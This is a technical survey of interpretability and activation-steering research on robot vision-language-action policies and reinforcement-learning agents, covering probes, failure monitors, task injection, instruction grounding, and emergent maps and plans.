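The formula guarantees the probe's output afterwards but not the robot's behaviour. To test this, the researchers fitted probes to 50 ordinary rollouts and tried to influence which part of an object π0.5 grasped, or which of two objects it chose. The wine-bottle task ran in LIBERO, with 100 rollouts per method, and the other tasks ran on a physical arm, with 50.

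| Wanted behaviour | Unmodified | Changed instruction | Fixed neurons | Probe-based correction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Banana, not metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Glass, not plastic, bowl for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

These are the strongest steering results for choices of this kind, and the correction adds only about 1% to the computing time. They also show that instructing the robot is a weak alternative. In the blender task, asking for the safer object made the robot slightly less likely to choose it, although with 50 rollouts that could be chance. Steering is more useful when a model follows instructions poorly, as these robots often do.

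Fifty successes out of 50 are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%, and the researchers warn that their method does not guarantee safety. After 50 rollouts of one task, it is also unclear whether the probe for "banana rather than fork" detects which object is dangerous in a blender or only distinguishes two ways of moving the arm. Testing the same probe on a spoon and a strawberry would help to settle this.

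Clipping the policy's output so that the arm could not leave the permitted range also worked well for controlling the height of a lift. This method was far simpler and required no access to the activations, though for the lower limit the researchers had to start correcting 4 centimetres early. Drawing up to 100 candidate movements and choosing one that met the limit succeeded less than 10% of the time and made each decision almost seven times slower. Internal steering is therefore most useful for properties that are hard to calculate from the commanded movement, such as which part of a mug the robot will grasp.

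All of these rollouts used π0.5, so they don't show which designs are easiest to steer. The conference abstract says action-related properties are "poorly linearly separable" in OpenVLA but easy to recover in π0.5. The full paper reports useful linear information in both designs, and a larger gap between simulated and real data than between the two designs.

### Filtering for success

An operator who wants a robot to fail less often may not know which feature to change. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, fit a filter to activations from successful and failed rollouts of the same task. In most of their experiments, they apply the filter to the part of the model that generates the actions.

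They start by measuring the variance λ of the activations along each direction, separately for successes and failures, and turn it into a weight between 0 and 1:

μ = λ / (λ + a⁻²)

where a is a setting that controls how much the filter lets through. The filter should keep directions that have a high weight s in successful rollouts and a low weight f in failed ones. When the two sets of rollouts share the same directions, the combined weight is

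c = 1 / (1/s + 1/(1 − f) − 1)

A direction with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1 gets a combined weight of 0.82. One with a weight of 0.9 in both gets only 0.10, because it doesn't distinguish success from failure. If C is the matrix that applies these weights, the steered activation is

h′ = (1 − β)·h + β·C·h

with β between 0 and 1.

The table gives the success rate without modification and the change in percentage points for a version that applies one filter throughout. MetaWorld is a set of short simulated tabletop tasks, and RoboCasa is a set of simulated kitchens with varying layouts and objects. Diffusion Policy is a robot policy without a vision-language backbone. "Fine-tuning" means further training on the same 15 rollouts per task that the filter used, and "one direction" means adding the average difference between successes and failures.

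| Policy and tasks | Unmodified | Fine-tuning | SAE steering | One direction | COAST |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| π0.5, LIBERO long tasks | 43% | −3 | +17 | +4 | +33 |
| π0.5, ten MetaWorld tasks | 69% | −16 | +8 | +10 | +25 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | −9 | +9 | +2 | +15 |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | −9 | +10 | +3 | +16 |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32% | not tested | +10 | +4 | +13 |

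On three tasks with a physical arm, the success rate rose by an average of 40 percentage points, with 15 trials per task. The largest gains in simulation are partly due to the use of undertrained models. Miao and colleagues used early training checkpoints for LIBERO and MetaWorld because fully trained models fail too rarely to supply examples of failure. Jin and colleagues measured a success rate of about 97% for a fully trained π0.5 on LIBERO, so further training would have produced most of the improvement that COAST did there. The RoboCasa results for GR00T and Diffusion Policy are more relevant to deployed robots because those models were fully trained.

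The paper states that each task had 30 test rollouts, but all ten LIBERO scores used to calculate the 33-point gain are multiples of 1/15, which suggests there were only 15. With so few rollouts, the results for single tasks are very uncertain, but the average gain is too large to be due to chance.

Miao and colleagues conclude that the policies already contain the knowledge they need but fail to turn it into movement. However, the filter may help simply because it shrinks most activations. None of its weights is above 1, and on MetaWorld it preserves only about 1% of the 1,024 dimensions. With β = 0.2, it would reduce nearly all the others by about a fifth. A filter of the same strength that preserves random directions would show how much of the benefit depends on the chosen directions, but the main results don't include one.

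The gain for Diffusion Policy, whatever its cause, cannot depend on features inherited from a language model. Researchers had already used conceptors, the mathematical tool behind the filter, to steer language models, so COAST shows that a tool can transfer from language models to robots even if no features do.

### Features with more than one dimension

A standard SAE represents each feature as a single direction, which is poorly suited to a quantity like gripper position. Position has three coordinates, and an SAE may split it into many features that each cover a small region. Strengthening one of these features moves the activation along a straight line and may take it outside the model's normal range.

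*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) instead gives each feature a small block of directions. For feature g, z_g is a short list of numbers, usually three, where an SAE has only one, and D_g is a matrix with one direction per number:

x̂ = Σ_g z_g·D_g

The whole block is either active or inactive. Its length indicates how strongly the feature is present, and its individual numbers indicate which variety of the feature is present. In π0.5, one block responds to containers in the camera images and to words for containers in the instruction. Different words activate different parts of the block. Another block varies with the gripper's position in space, although the model receives only joint angles.

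To compare the two methods fairly, the researchers trained both on about 52 million activations from 45,344 recordings, without averaging over positions. They placed two objects at opposite ends of a table, told the policy to pick up one, and searched for the fewest features that would redirect its first movement toward the other. They then tested those features in 52 new combinations of scene and instruction. The score is the share of full activation patching's effect that the chosen features reproduced.

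| Where the edit was made | Blocks: number, score | SAE features: number, score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Noun in the instruction, layer 3 | 2.2, 83.8% | 3.5, 81.9% |
| Image positions, layer 7 | 20.4, 84.6% | 36.3, 97.3% |
| Position that produces the action, layer 23 | 1.0, 99.7% | 1.0, 98.2% |

Editing the noun or the image takes fewer blocks than SAE features, and the paper describes the blocks as more compact for both. But each block contains three numbers, so editing the noun takes about 6.5 numbers with blocks and 3.5 with an SAE, and editing the image takes about 61 with blocks and 36 with an SAE. SAE features also transferred better to new scenes when the researchers edited the image.

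In complete rollouts, the researchers edited the noun throughout each attempt, with three pairs of objects and 60 attempts per method. The robot put the other object in the basket in 93.3% of attempts with the blocks and 75.0% with SAE features. This redirected the robot much more reliably than Jin and colleagues did with coloured chips, but the edit changes the policy's representation of a word, and a user could get the same result by typing the other noun. The researchers tested the image and position edits only on the first predicted movement. In a full rollout, an image edit would have to follow the object as it moves across the camera's view.

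### Detecting failure

Monitoring a robot for failures is easier than steering it, because a feature can predict a failure without causing it. A useful monitor must warn early enough for someone to stop the robot, without raising so many false alarms that people ignore it. It should also work on tasks outside its training data.

Jin and colleagues tested whether OpenVLA's activations distinguish successful rollouts from failed ones. They averaged the SAE features over each rollout and trained a probe on these averages. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 79% to 93% across the four LIBERO suites. A probe trained on the original activations did better in every suite, at 89% to 98%. A probe given only the task's identity scored 54% to 64%, so differences in task difficulty explain little of the result.

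This test doesn't show that the probe can foresee a failure, because the average includes the end of the rollout. By then, a failed attempt may be easy to recognise, for example because the arm has been stuck for many steps. A test of foresight would have to limit the probe to the first part of each rollout. The scores also don't show how the probe would do on a new task, because cross-validation held out individual rollouts, not whole tasks.

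The lower accuracies would also cause many false alarms. If a robot succeeds in 95 of 100 attempts, a probe that correctly classifies 79% of successes and 79% of failures would catch about four of the five failures and raise about 20 false alarms. With 98% accuracy on both, it would catch nearly all the failures and raise about two false alarms. The original activations are clearly better than the SAE features for this purpose, though they are harder to interpret.

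A detector would be more likely to work on new tasks if failures looked alike across tasks. Miao and colleagues argue that they do, because filters fitted to one task often helped with another, especially when the two tasks' failures occupied similar directions. The correlation between this similarity and the benefit was 0.30 on LIBERO and 0.49 on RoboCasa, while similarity between successes did not predict the benefit. But some of the reported gains are impossible given the paper's main results. For example, a filter from another task is reported to add 67 points on a task where the unmodified policy already succeeds 80% of the time. The correlations depend on these figures, which are wrong unless the experiments used a different baseline.

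Swann and colleagues propose warning users when a policy relies on memorised features. Since their classifier labels about 90% or more of the features as memorised, such features are probably active in most successful rollouts too. A useful warning would therefore have to depend on an unusual amount or pattern of this activity, and their experiments do not show whether that would precede a failure.

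*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* identifies a more specific candidate, a block in π0.5's ninth layer that becomes active when the gripper misses an object and the robot tries again. The researchers used it to find such moments in DROID and flagged about 6.5% of the recordings. They then fine-tuned π0.5 on DROID without letting it learn from the flagged movements, which made up 1.38% of the training tokens. When they closed the gripper by hand before a grasp, the robot took an average of 12.9 seconds to reopen it, compared with 3.1 after normal training and 4.3 when they left out random movements instead. (The paper's text gives 14.25 and 1.89 seconds for the first two, apparently from a smaller set of trials.) The robot still succeeded in all 20 undisturbed attempts.

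The block therefore identifies much of the data from which the policy learns to recover. As a monitor, it would detect a missed grasp only after it happened, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate. It could still be useful for stopping a robot after several failed attempts at the same object.

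## Does the robot act on the instruction or on what it has seen before?

When a robot is told to put the soup in the basket and does so, it may have found the soup in the camera image and reached for it. Or it may have recognised a scene from its training and repeated the movements it learned there. Both approaches work in a familiar scene, so researchers have to change the instruction, the scene or the activations to find out which one the robot is using.

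Grant and colleagues tested all three kinds of change on five vision-language-action models and ACT, the small policy without language. They conclude that the robots mostly repeat movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. Their tests with altered instructions support part of this conclusion, but their most striking result, from injecting activations, supports it much less than it seems to.

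### Injecting one task into another

Cross-task injection extends activation patching from a single step to a whole rollout. The researchers first run π0.5 on task A and store the activations of two layers of its action expert at every time step. They then start task B, with its own scene and instruction. At each step, they overwrite the same two layers, at all 50 movement positions, with the activations stored at that step of task A. The robot still receives new images of task B's scene throughout.

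Grant and colleagues reason that if the stored activations represent a task such as "pick up the cup", the robot should perform that task on the objects in scene B. If the activations represent coordinates, the robot should move as it did in task A, whatever objects are in scene B.

To score a step, they compare the injected movement a with the movements a_A and a_B from ordinary rollouts of the two tasks:

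Δ = cos(a, a_A) − cos(a, a_B)

Suppose that task A calls for a movement to the right, (1, 0), and task B for a movement forwards, (0, 1). An injected movement of (0.8, 0.6) gives Δ = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so it follows task A. The override rate is the share of steps that follow task A, leaving out ties, where Δ lies between −0.05 and 0.05. If four steps out of ten follow A, one follows B and five are ties, the override rate is 4/5, or 80%. If the ties count too, and Δ is slightly positive in two of them, the rate is 6/10, or 60%. (The paper's formula counts steps, but its text presents the results as shares of rollouts.)

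| Model | Rollouts | Override, ties excluded | Override, ties included | Success at task B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

Ties make no difference for π0.5 but a large one for X-VLA, where 60% of steps are ties. X-VLA's figure is 52.8% using the gripper's velocity and 39.5% using the commanded movement. GR00T's 6.7% also uses velocity, and since only 5.6% of its cases are ties, most of the drop from 57.0% must come from the change of measure. The result depends so much on the choice of measure that it is hard to draw any conclusion about GR00T from it.

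SmolVLA's override rate of 52.1% combines the results of injecting activations into its action expert (78.6%) and into its backbone (25.6%). Grant and colleagues attribute its resistance to the way its layers alternate between the two networks. But their edits to SmolVLA replaced only what the feed-forward part of each layer adds, leaving the rest of the residual stream intact, and a less complete replacement would also lower the rate. ACT's result doesn't inform the comparison, because the injected activations never reached its output.

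Random vectors of the same length produced an override rate of 45.5% in π0.5, about chance level, so the content of the activations matters. Their order matters less, since shuffling the time steps of task A lowered the override rate only from 100% to 87%. A shuffled recording cannot be a working movement plan, so the measure must partly reflect the general direction in which the arm travels. A stricter comparison, based on the shape of the whole path, still favoured task A in 90.7% of rollouts on LIBERO-Goal, but in only 45.8% of 24 rollouts on the long tasks.

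### The same test on a physical arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e arm, after fine-tuning π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. When they told the robot to put a soft toy in a bowl but injected the activations for stacking blocks, it stacked the blocks in 26 of 26 rollouts. When they swapped the two tasks, it moved the toy in 18 of 26 rollouts, and in the other eight it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. Without injection, the robot never did the task it had not been told to do, and with random vectors it did so once in 48 rollouts.

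They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 rollouts, the arm went to the recorded position and either closed its gripper on empty air or picked up whichever block was there instead.

The injection itself could produce this result in any robot, so the result is not strong evidence that movements are bound to coordinates. The researchers overwrote the last two of the expert's 18 layers, and nothing after those layers can bring the camera image back into the calculation. Because they also reused the original noise, the injection reproduces the recorded action exactly. The arm therefore carried out movements computed for the earlier scene, which end at the earlier position even if the policy normally tracks objects perfectly.

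The experiment shows that the expert's last layers contain a nearly finished movement rather than a general description of the task. Without injection, the same policy reached the moved object, so the experiment doesn't show that the policy replays movements on its own.

Partial injection is more informative because the current image still has some influence. On LIBERO-Goal, the robot followed task A in 4 of 35 rollouts when the stored activations had 25% of the weight in the mixture, and in 34 of 35 when the stored and live activations had equal weight. The increase may be so sharp because the stored activations don't change in response to what happens, while the live ones become unreliable once the arm has left its usual path.

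### Removing the instruction

Tests that alter the instruction don't change the network, so they are better evidence of how the policy normally works. The table gives Grant and colleagues' success rates with the correct instruction and with an empty one. They did not report the combinations missing from it.

| Model | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 91.0% → 55.0% | 92.6% → 5.8% |
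| OFT | 100% → 96.0% | 92.0% → 58.0% | 98.0% → 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60.0% | 98.0% → 48.0% | 94.0% → 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% → 70.0% | | 97.0% → 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0.0% | | |

All ten LIBERO-Goal tasks take place in the same scene, so the image doesn't show which one the robot should do. A policy that always did the same task would succeed 10% of the time, and without an instruction none of the models does much better. A robot that ignored language could not succeed in over 90% of rollouts. In LIBERO-Object, the scene usually shows which task to do, and OFT hardly needs the instruction. The models therefore use language when the scene doesn't identify the task and can often succeed without it otherwise.

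How much a model depends on the instruction varies widely, and the individual figures are less certain than they look. Each of π0.5's figures comes from 500 rollouts, but those rollouts use only one starting arrangement per task. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5 without an instruction had a 56.6% success rate on LIBERO-Object, nearly twice Grant and colleagues' figure, and 10.2% on LIBERO-Goal, which is similar to theirs.

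Grant and colleagues made a much stronger claim in an earlier version of the study. Based on three models and about 25,000 rollouts, they wrote in the abstract that empty instructions left success at its normal level and that the language pathway was "read but not used". Their November 2026 results contradict this, so anyone who cites the study for the claim that robot policies are effectively vision-only is relying on a finding they have since revised.

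They also put "do not" in front of π0.5's usual instruction, and the model did the task anyway in 96.7% of 30 rollouts. This is worrying for anyone who wants to stop a robot by talking to it, but it doesn't show that the robot ignores language. The instruction still names the task, and robot recordings normally come with descriptions of what the robot did, so a model has little chance to learn how "not" should change its movements.

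A linear probe on the late layers identifies the type of instruction (correct, empty, negated and so on) with over 99% accuracy in every model that takes language. Grant and colleagues conclude that the models encode the instruction but use it only when the scene is ambiguous. But these types are easy to tell apart, since one has no words and another begins with a negation, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the activations encode which object the robot should pick up.

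### The goal in the backbone, the coordinates in the expert

Grant and colleagues propose that the backbone selects the goal and the action expert works out the movement. Their best evidence comes from experiments that replaced the instruction with filler words and then restored the goal by editing the backbone's activations. For π0.5, they added the same direction, the average difference in activations between the real instruction and the filler, at every position of the instruction.

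| Condition in π0.5 | Successful rollouts |
|---|---:|
| Real instruction | 139 of 150 |
| Filler words only | 12 of 150 |
| Filler plus the goal's direction, layer 2 | 113 of 150 |
| Filler plus a random direction | 6 of 150 |
| Filler plus another task's direction | 2 of 150 |

One direction in an early layer is therefore enough to select a complete behaviour. The same method has long worked for steering language models, so this is a clear case of transfer. In GR00T, a separate correction at each position restored the goal in 93 of 100 rollouts. SmolVLA and X-VLA also responded, though less reliably, but OFT, which has no separate action expert, did not. The researchers calculated the directions from rollouts of the same tasks in the same scenes, so the edit recovers a goal that the policy can already reach. They didn't test whether the edit could override a competing instruction.

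The evidence that the expert lacks the goal is weaker. A classifier identified the task from π0.5's backbone with up to 76.4% accuracy, but it also reached 66.4% on the expert. In SmolVLA, by contrast, probes recovered the state of the robot and scene much better from the expert than from the backbone. Injecting another task's activations into SmolVLA's expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while injecting them into the backbone made it stall. These results suggest that the two networks are only partly specialized.

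It is also unclear whether the expert's coordinates are positions in the workspace or positions relative to the rest of the scene, such as the edge of the table. Grant and colleagues note that moving the entire simulated world by a fixed amount would distinguish the two, but they did not run that test.

### Influence is not understanding

Wulff and Cangelosi replaced words in the instruction with synonyms or more general terms ("fruit" for "apple"), reversed directions ("left" for "right"), named objects that were not in the scene, or deleted the instruction altogether. They then estimated how much each change affected the movements that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 predicted on recordings of LIBERO's long tasks.

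Reversing directions in the instruction had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both action networks. Naming an absent object had little effect: about as much as using a synonym in GR00T, and less than changing the verb in π0.5. Attribution patching is unreliable for π0.5, but real patching also found strong effects from reversed directions in that model.

In GR00T, reversing a direction in the instruction barely changed the overall arrangement of activations, as measured by centred kernel alignment. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that words such as "left" and "right" have similar representations because people use them in similar contexts. A small internal difference can therefore greatly affect the movement, and a researcher who looked only at overall similarity would have missed the most important change.

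The study compares every predicted movement with the one recorded for the original instruction, so it measures how much the instruction influences the robot's movements, not whether the robot understands it correctly. Suppose the recorded arm moves to the left plate and the instruction is changed to say "right". The error rises whether the robot correctly moves to the right plate or moves up towards the ceiling.

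*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot trained on examples in which the word "red" went together with a downward movement. When the researchers put the red object at the top, the word could still trigger the downward movement. The instruction clearly influences the robot, but the robot has not connected "red" with the red object.

These results are compatible with Grant and colleagues' finding that robots often succeed without an instruction. Changing a word can alter the predicted movement at one moment without changing the outcome of the rollout, because the robot receives new images and can correct itself. When an instruction names an absent object, the scene may still show the usual task, which would explain why the effect is small. Wulff and Cangelosi discuss the apparent conflict with the March 2026 version of Grant and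 colleagues' study. The current version makes weaker claims, so the two studies now conflict less.

### What studies of language grounding usually test

Guo and colleagues reviewed 105 papers and found similar gaps between evidence and claims. For each paper, they identified what language was supposed to contribute and what kinds of evidence the experiments provided.

| Evidence reported | Papers |
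|---|---:|
| A change to the language component affects behaviour | 97 (92.4%) |
| A comparison addresses the main alternative explanation | 85 (81.0%) |
| Researchers or the system check the language-based content against the scene or physical constraints | 76 (72.4%) |
| An observed outcome leads to a revision that changes a later action | 30 (28.6%) |

They warn against four inferences. A plan in readable words may be wrong, or the robot may not use it. A revised plan doesn't count as a correction unless the robot acts differently. A successful rollout doesn't show that language caused the success. Language that feeds directly into movement is not necessarily better grounded than language that only selects among existing skills. In one of their examples, replacing the action module of a robot model called CogACT substantially changed the success rate, although the vision-language part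 stayed the same.

The table is more encouraging than the warnings because most papers include a targeted test. But such a test may show only that language has an influence, as Wulff and Cangelosi's does. The percentages don't represent the whole field, because the reviewers chose papers to cover a range of mechanisms. One author led the classification, and the team didn't measure agreement between independent readers.

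### Remembered scenes and remembered places

A robot can respond to language and still repeat what it learned in training. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show this with six models on five LIBERO-Object tasks. They recorded where the gripper first closed, which reveals where the robot was heading even if it then failed the task.

In the first experiment, the requested object and another object switched places while the instruction stayed the same. Five models almost always closed the gripper at the requested object's old position. π0.5 usually did so too, but reached the requested object in its new position in 42 of 200 rollouts.

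When the scene stayed the same but the instruction asked for a different object in it, OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA still went to the location for the scene's original task. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the requested object had been in its own training task, even though it was now somewhere else. The instruction does change where these three models move the arm, but it selects a location remembered from training.

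This contradicts Grant and colleagues' finding that changing the object's name did not significantly change where π0.5's gripper ended up. On LIBERO-Object, their measure may have missed a difference because every task ends at a basket, so the gripper can finish in the same position whichever object it picked up.

The results of Fang and colleagues are harder to reconcile with these findings. They gave robots new but feasible instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes. π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% of rollouts and the task it had been trained on in that scene in 60.9%, so it seems to have relied more on the scene than on the instruction. This may partly be because many of the new instructions involve objects that were only in the background during fine-tuning, so the model had not learned locations for them. When Fang and colleagues removed the old task's target in one group of tasks,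 π0.5's success at the new ones rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether π0.5 can still find a named object in the image. The instruction can affect the robot's movements by two routes. Image positions in the backbone can attend to the object's name, and the action expert then attends to those positions. The expert can also attend to the words directly. The researchers blocked each route in 200 rollouts in which objects had been moved. They used a stricter count that excluded places associated with other tasks.

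| Route blocked | Rollouts that reached the moved object |
|---|---:|
| Neither | 29 of 200 |
| Through the image | 0 of 200 |
| Directly from the words | 64 of 200 |

The image route therefore helps π0.5 find the object, while the direct route pulls the arm towards the old place. In the original scenes, both routes lead to the same place, and the arm still reached successfully 199 times out of 200 when the direct route was blocked, so testing only in familiar scenes would make the direct route seem hardly to matter.

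They used this result to correct the robot while it was running. Let v be the velocity that the action expert predicts, v_g the part that disappears when the main camera's image positions can't attend to object names, and v_d the part that disappears when the expert can't attend to the instruction. The corrected velocity is

ṽ = v + 5·v_g − v_d

On LIBERO-Object with moved objects, the correction raised the share of rollouts that reached the target from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the share that succeeded from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the ordinary LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The researchers chose the factor of 5 partly on starting positions also used in the evaluation, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. Still, the correction involves no training and gives the robot no information about the object's location, so at least some of the failures must come from how the policy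 uses what it has learned.

Fang and colleagues' remedy strengthens the effect of the instruction as a whole, which can make the problem worse. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to a task in which a can of soup had been moved, the number of rollouts that reached the can fell from 21 to 5 out of 50. Most of the others went to the butter, which was now in the soup's old place.

### Is narrow training to blame?

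Most of these policies were fine-tuned on LIBERO, where an object stands in almost the same place in every demonstration of a task, so remembering the place is a good strategy. The replay may therefore come from narrow training rather than from being embodied. A text model fine-tuned on a handful of questions might memorise the answers in a similar way.

*LangForce* (2026) shows that some robot benchmarks barely test whether a model follows instructions. A model trained without any instructions succeeded in 44.6% of rollouts across 24 RoboCasa tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with them. The paper attributes the small gap to the close similarity between the training and test scenes.

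Grant and colleagues tried to rule out a shortage of data by fine-tuning π0.5 on 168, 512 or 1,693 LIBERO-Goal demonstrations. With each dataset, injection made the robot follow task A in all 54 rollouts. But all three datasets cover the same ten tasks and are about equally narrow, so narrow training data could still explain the result. Injection also overwrites the expert's final layers, so it would have reproduced the recorded movement even in a policy trained on far more varied data.

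Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0 and π0.5 on the same LIBERO demonstrations. Afterward, attention from an object's name followed the object to its new position in π0.5, as it does in PaliGemma, but not in π0. π0 had already lost this pattern during its general robot training, before the fine-tuning, while π0.5 had kept it. So narrow fine-tuning can't be the only cause of the loss, and general robot training doesn't always cause it. The comparison doesn't show what preserved the pattern in π0.5, because π0.5 had more varied training than π0 and also differs from it in other ways.

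Success also depended on how far the target was from its usual position. In scenes where the old place was left empty, π0.5 reached every target less than 20 centimetres away from it, 55% of those at 20 to 30 centimetres, and 24% of those further away. Similarly, the physical arm reached objects moved by 10 to 15 centimetres without injected activations. These policies seem to head for a familiar region and use the camera to adjust the last part of the movement, rather than simply playing back recordings.

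Training can also change the behaviour. RSS, a method that strengthens the role of the instruction and requires extra training, reached 78.8% of the moved objects on LIBERO-Object, compared with 22.0% for the ordinary π0.5. Another trained method, APT, reached only 12.4%, so extra training alone is not enough. Glossop and colleagues report that CAST, which adds counterfactual instructions to existing robot recordings, improves instruction following.

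If robots with the same kind of body follow instructions better after different training, embodiment alone can't explain why others follow them poorly. Embodiment may still make the problem more likely, because robot demonstrations are expensive, each one shows a single task, and the camera image often reveals which task it is. A direct test would be to fine-tune the same model on two datasets of equal size, one like LIBERO and one with randomly placed objects and several tasks per scene, and then repeat the tests with empty instructions and moved objects.

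## Do agents trained by trial and error develop maps, goals and plans?

Most robot policies learn by copying demonstrations, which may teach them to return to places where objects used to be. Agents trained by reinforcement learning don't copy demonstrations, and many have never processed any text. If they also develop maps, goals and plans that researchers can read and edit, these structures don't depend on language.

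In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens, and training adjusts the weights so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, for example, the agent introduced in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 at every step. "Model-free" means that the designers included no separate component for predicting the consequences of actions, so any such predictions have to develop inside the policy.

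### A goal that researchers can move

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent with 3.5 million parameters that looks for cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes separate. A simple classifier using three distances measured in the maze predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese.

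The agent's network is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Its activations form grids, called channels, in which each position corresponds to a part of the maze. Halfway through the network there are 128 channels of 16×16 activations, and the researchers could see that the activations in 11 of them tracked the cheese's location.

To test these channels, the researchers ran the agent in one maze while copying in the 11 channels' values from another. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, this changed the agent's preferred move at the fork in 11% of cases. When it was in a different place, the move changed in 40%. Even if the channels represented the goal perfectly, the second figure would not be 100%, because two different cheese positions often require the same turn.

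Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often made the agent walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. The researchers measured this by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct path to the target. In 13×13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. With a probability of 0.647 per move, an agent would complete a ten-move direct path only about 1% of the time, though it may still reach the target by a less direct one. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

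Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing a goal, but the channels might only record where the cheese is, while later layers determine whether the agent goes there. That interpretation fits well with the fact that the agent sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

### Maps without sight

The maze agent sees the whole maze from above, so it doesn't need to remember it. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents that see nothing. Each agent moves through a simulated copy of a real house and has to reach a point given by coordinates, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start. It senses only its own movement, so it can detect a wall only by trying to move forward and failing. In unfamiliar houses, the agents reached the goal 95% of the time. Agents without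 memory almost never reached it, and performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps.

To find out what the memory contained, the researchers took an agent's final memory after it had reached its goal and gave it to a new agent at the original starting point. Path efficiency, which compares the route with the shortest possible one and counts failures as zero, was 62.9% for the original agents and 85.0% for the new ones, which skipped many of the detours. But new agents with an empty memory scored about 72%, so the transplanted memory accounts for only about 13 points of the improvement. Memories from an untrained network that had followed the same route gave no benefit. The trained memory was just as useful for travelling from the goal back to the start.

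The researchers also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the memory. They scored each plan by dividing the area where the predicted and true free space overlapped by the total area that either covered. The score averaged 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained ones. Some of the map comes from the decoder, because it had learned what houses usually look like. For example, when an agent had followed one wall, the decoder often added a parallel wall to make a corridor.

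In agents with a depth camera, Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of such a map. They suspect that maps develop only when the task has no easier solution, which would make them less likely in robots, since most have cameras. Training conditions also mattered. A blind agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest routes, and it succeeded every time in that house and never in a new one. Robot policies fine-tuned on LIBERO's fixed layouts have a milder form of the same problem.

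A more famous claim about maps concerns grid cells, neurons in animal brains that fire at regularly spaced locations as the animal moves. Banino and colleagues (2018) found similar units in a recurrent network trained to track its position, and built a navigation agent that used them. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete replied in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) that such units depend on the modellers' choices. Li, Deng and Wang reproduced them with suitable training settings in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020), but also found grid-like behaviour in networks for tasks that don't involve space. Grid-like units are therefore weak evidence that learning to navigate produces a map. The blind agents are better evidence, because nothing in their training rewarded them for representing positions or floor plans.

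### Reading and changing a plan

A planning agent has to represent actions it has not yet taken. In Sokoban, an agent must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid. It can't pull a box, so a single bad push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban agent whose network has three layers and runs all of them three times before each move. Each layer's memory holds 32 numbers for every square of the board.

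Their probe takes g, the 32 numbers at one square, and calculates a score w_k·g for each of five possible answers: the next box to leave the square will go up, down, left or right, or no box will leave it again. The researchers got the correct answers for training from what the agent went on to do. Another probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next enter the square. The predictions for all the squares form arrows that usually connect boxes to targets. Both probes did much better than probes fitted to the board itself, so the network had already computed much of this information.

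The researchers tried to change the plan by adding the probe's direction for the answer they wanted. They designed levels with a short and a long route, then added the direction for "never" at squares on the short route and the direction for the first move at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates for edits to the agent's route and to a box's route, and for random directions of similar size.

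| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random | Box's route | Random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

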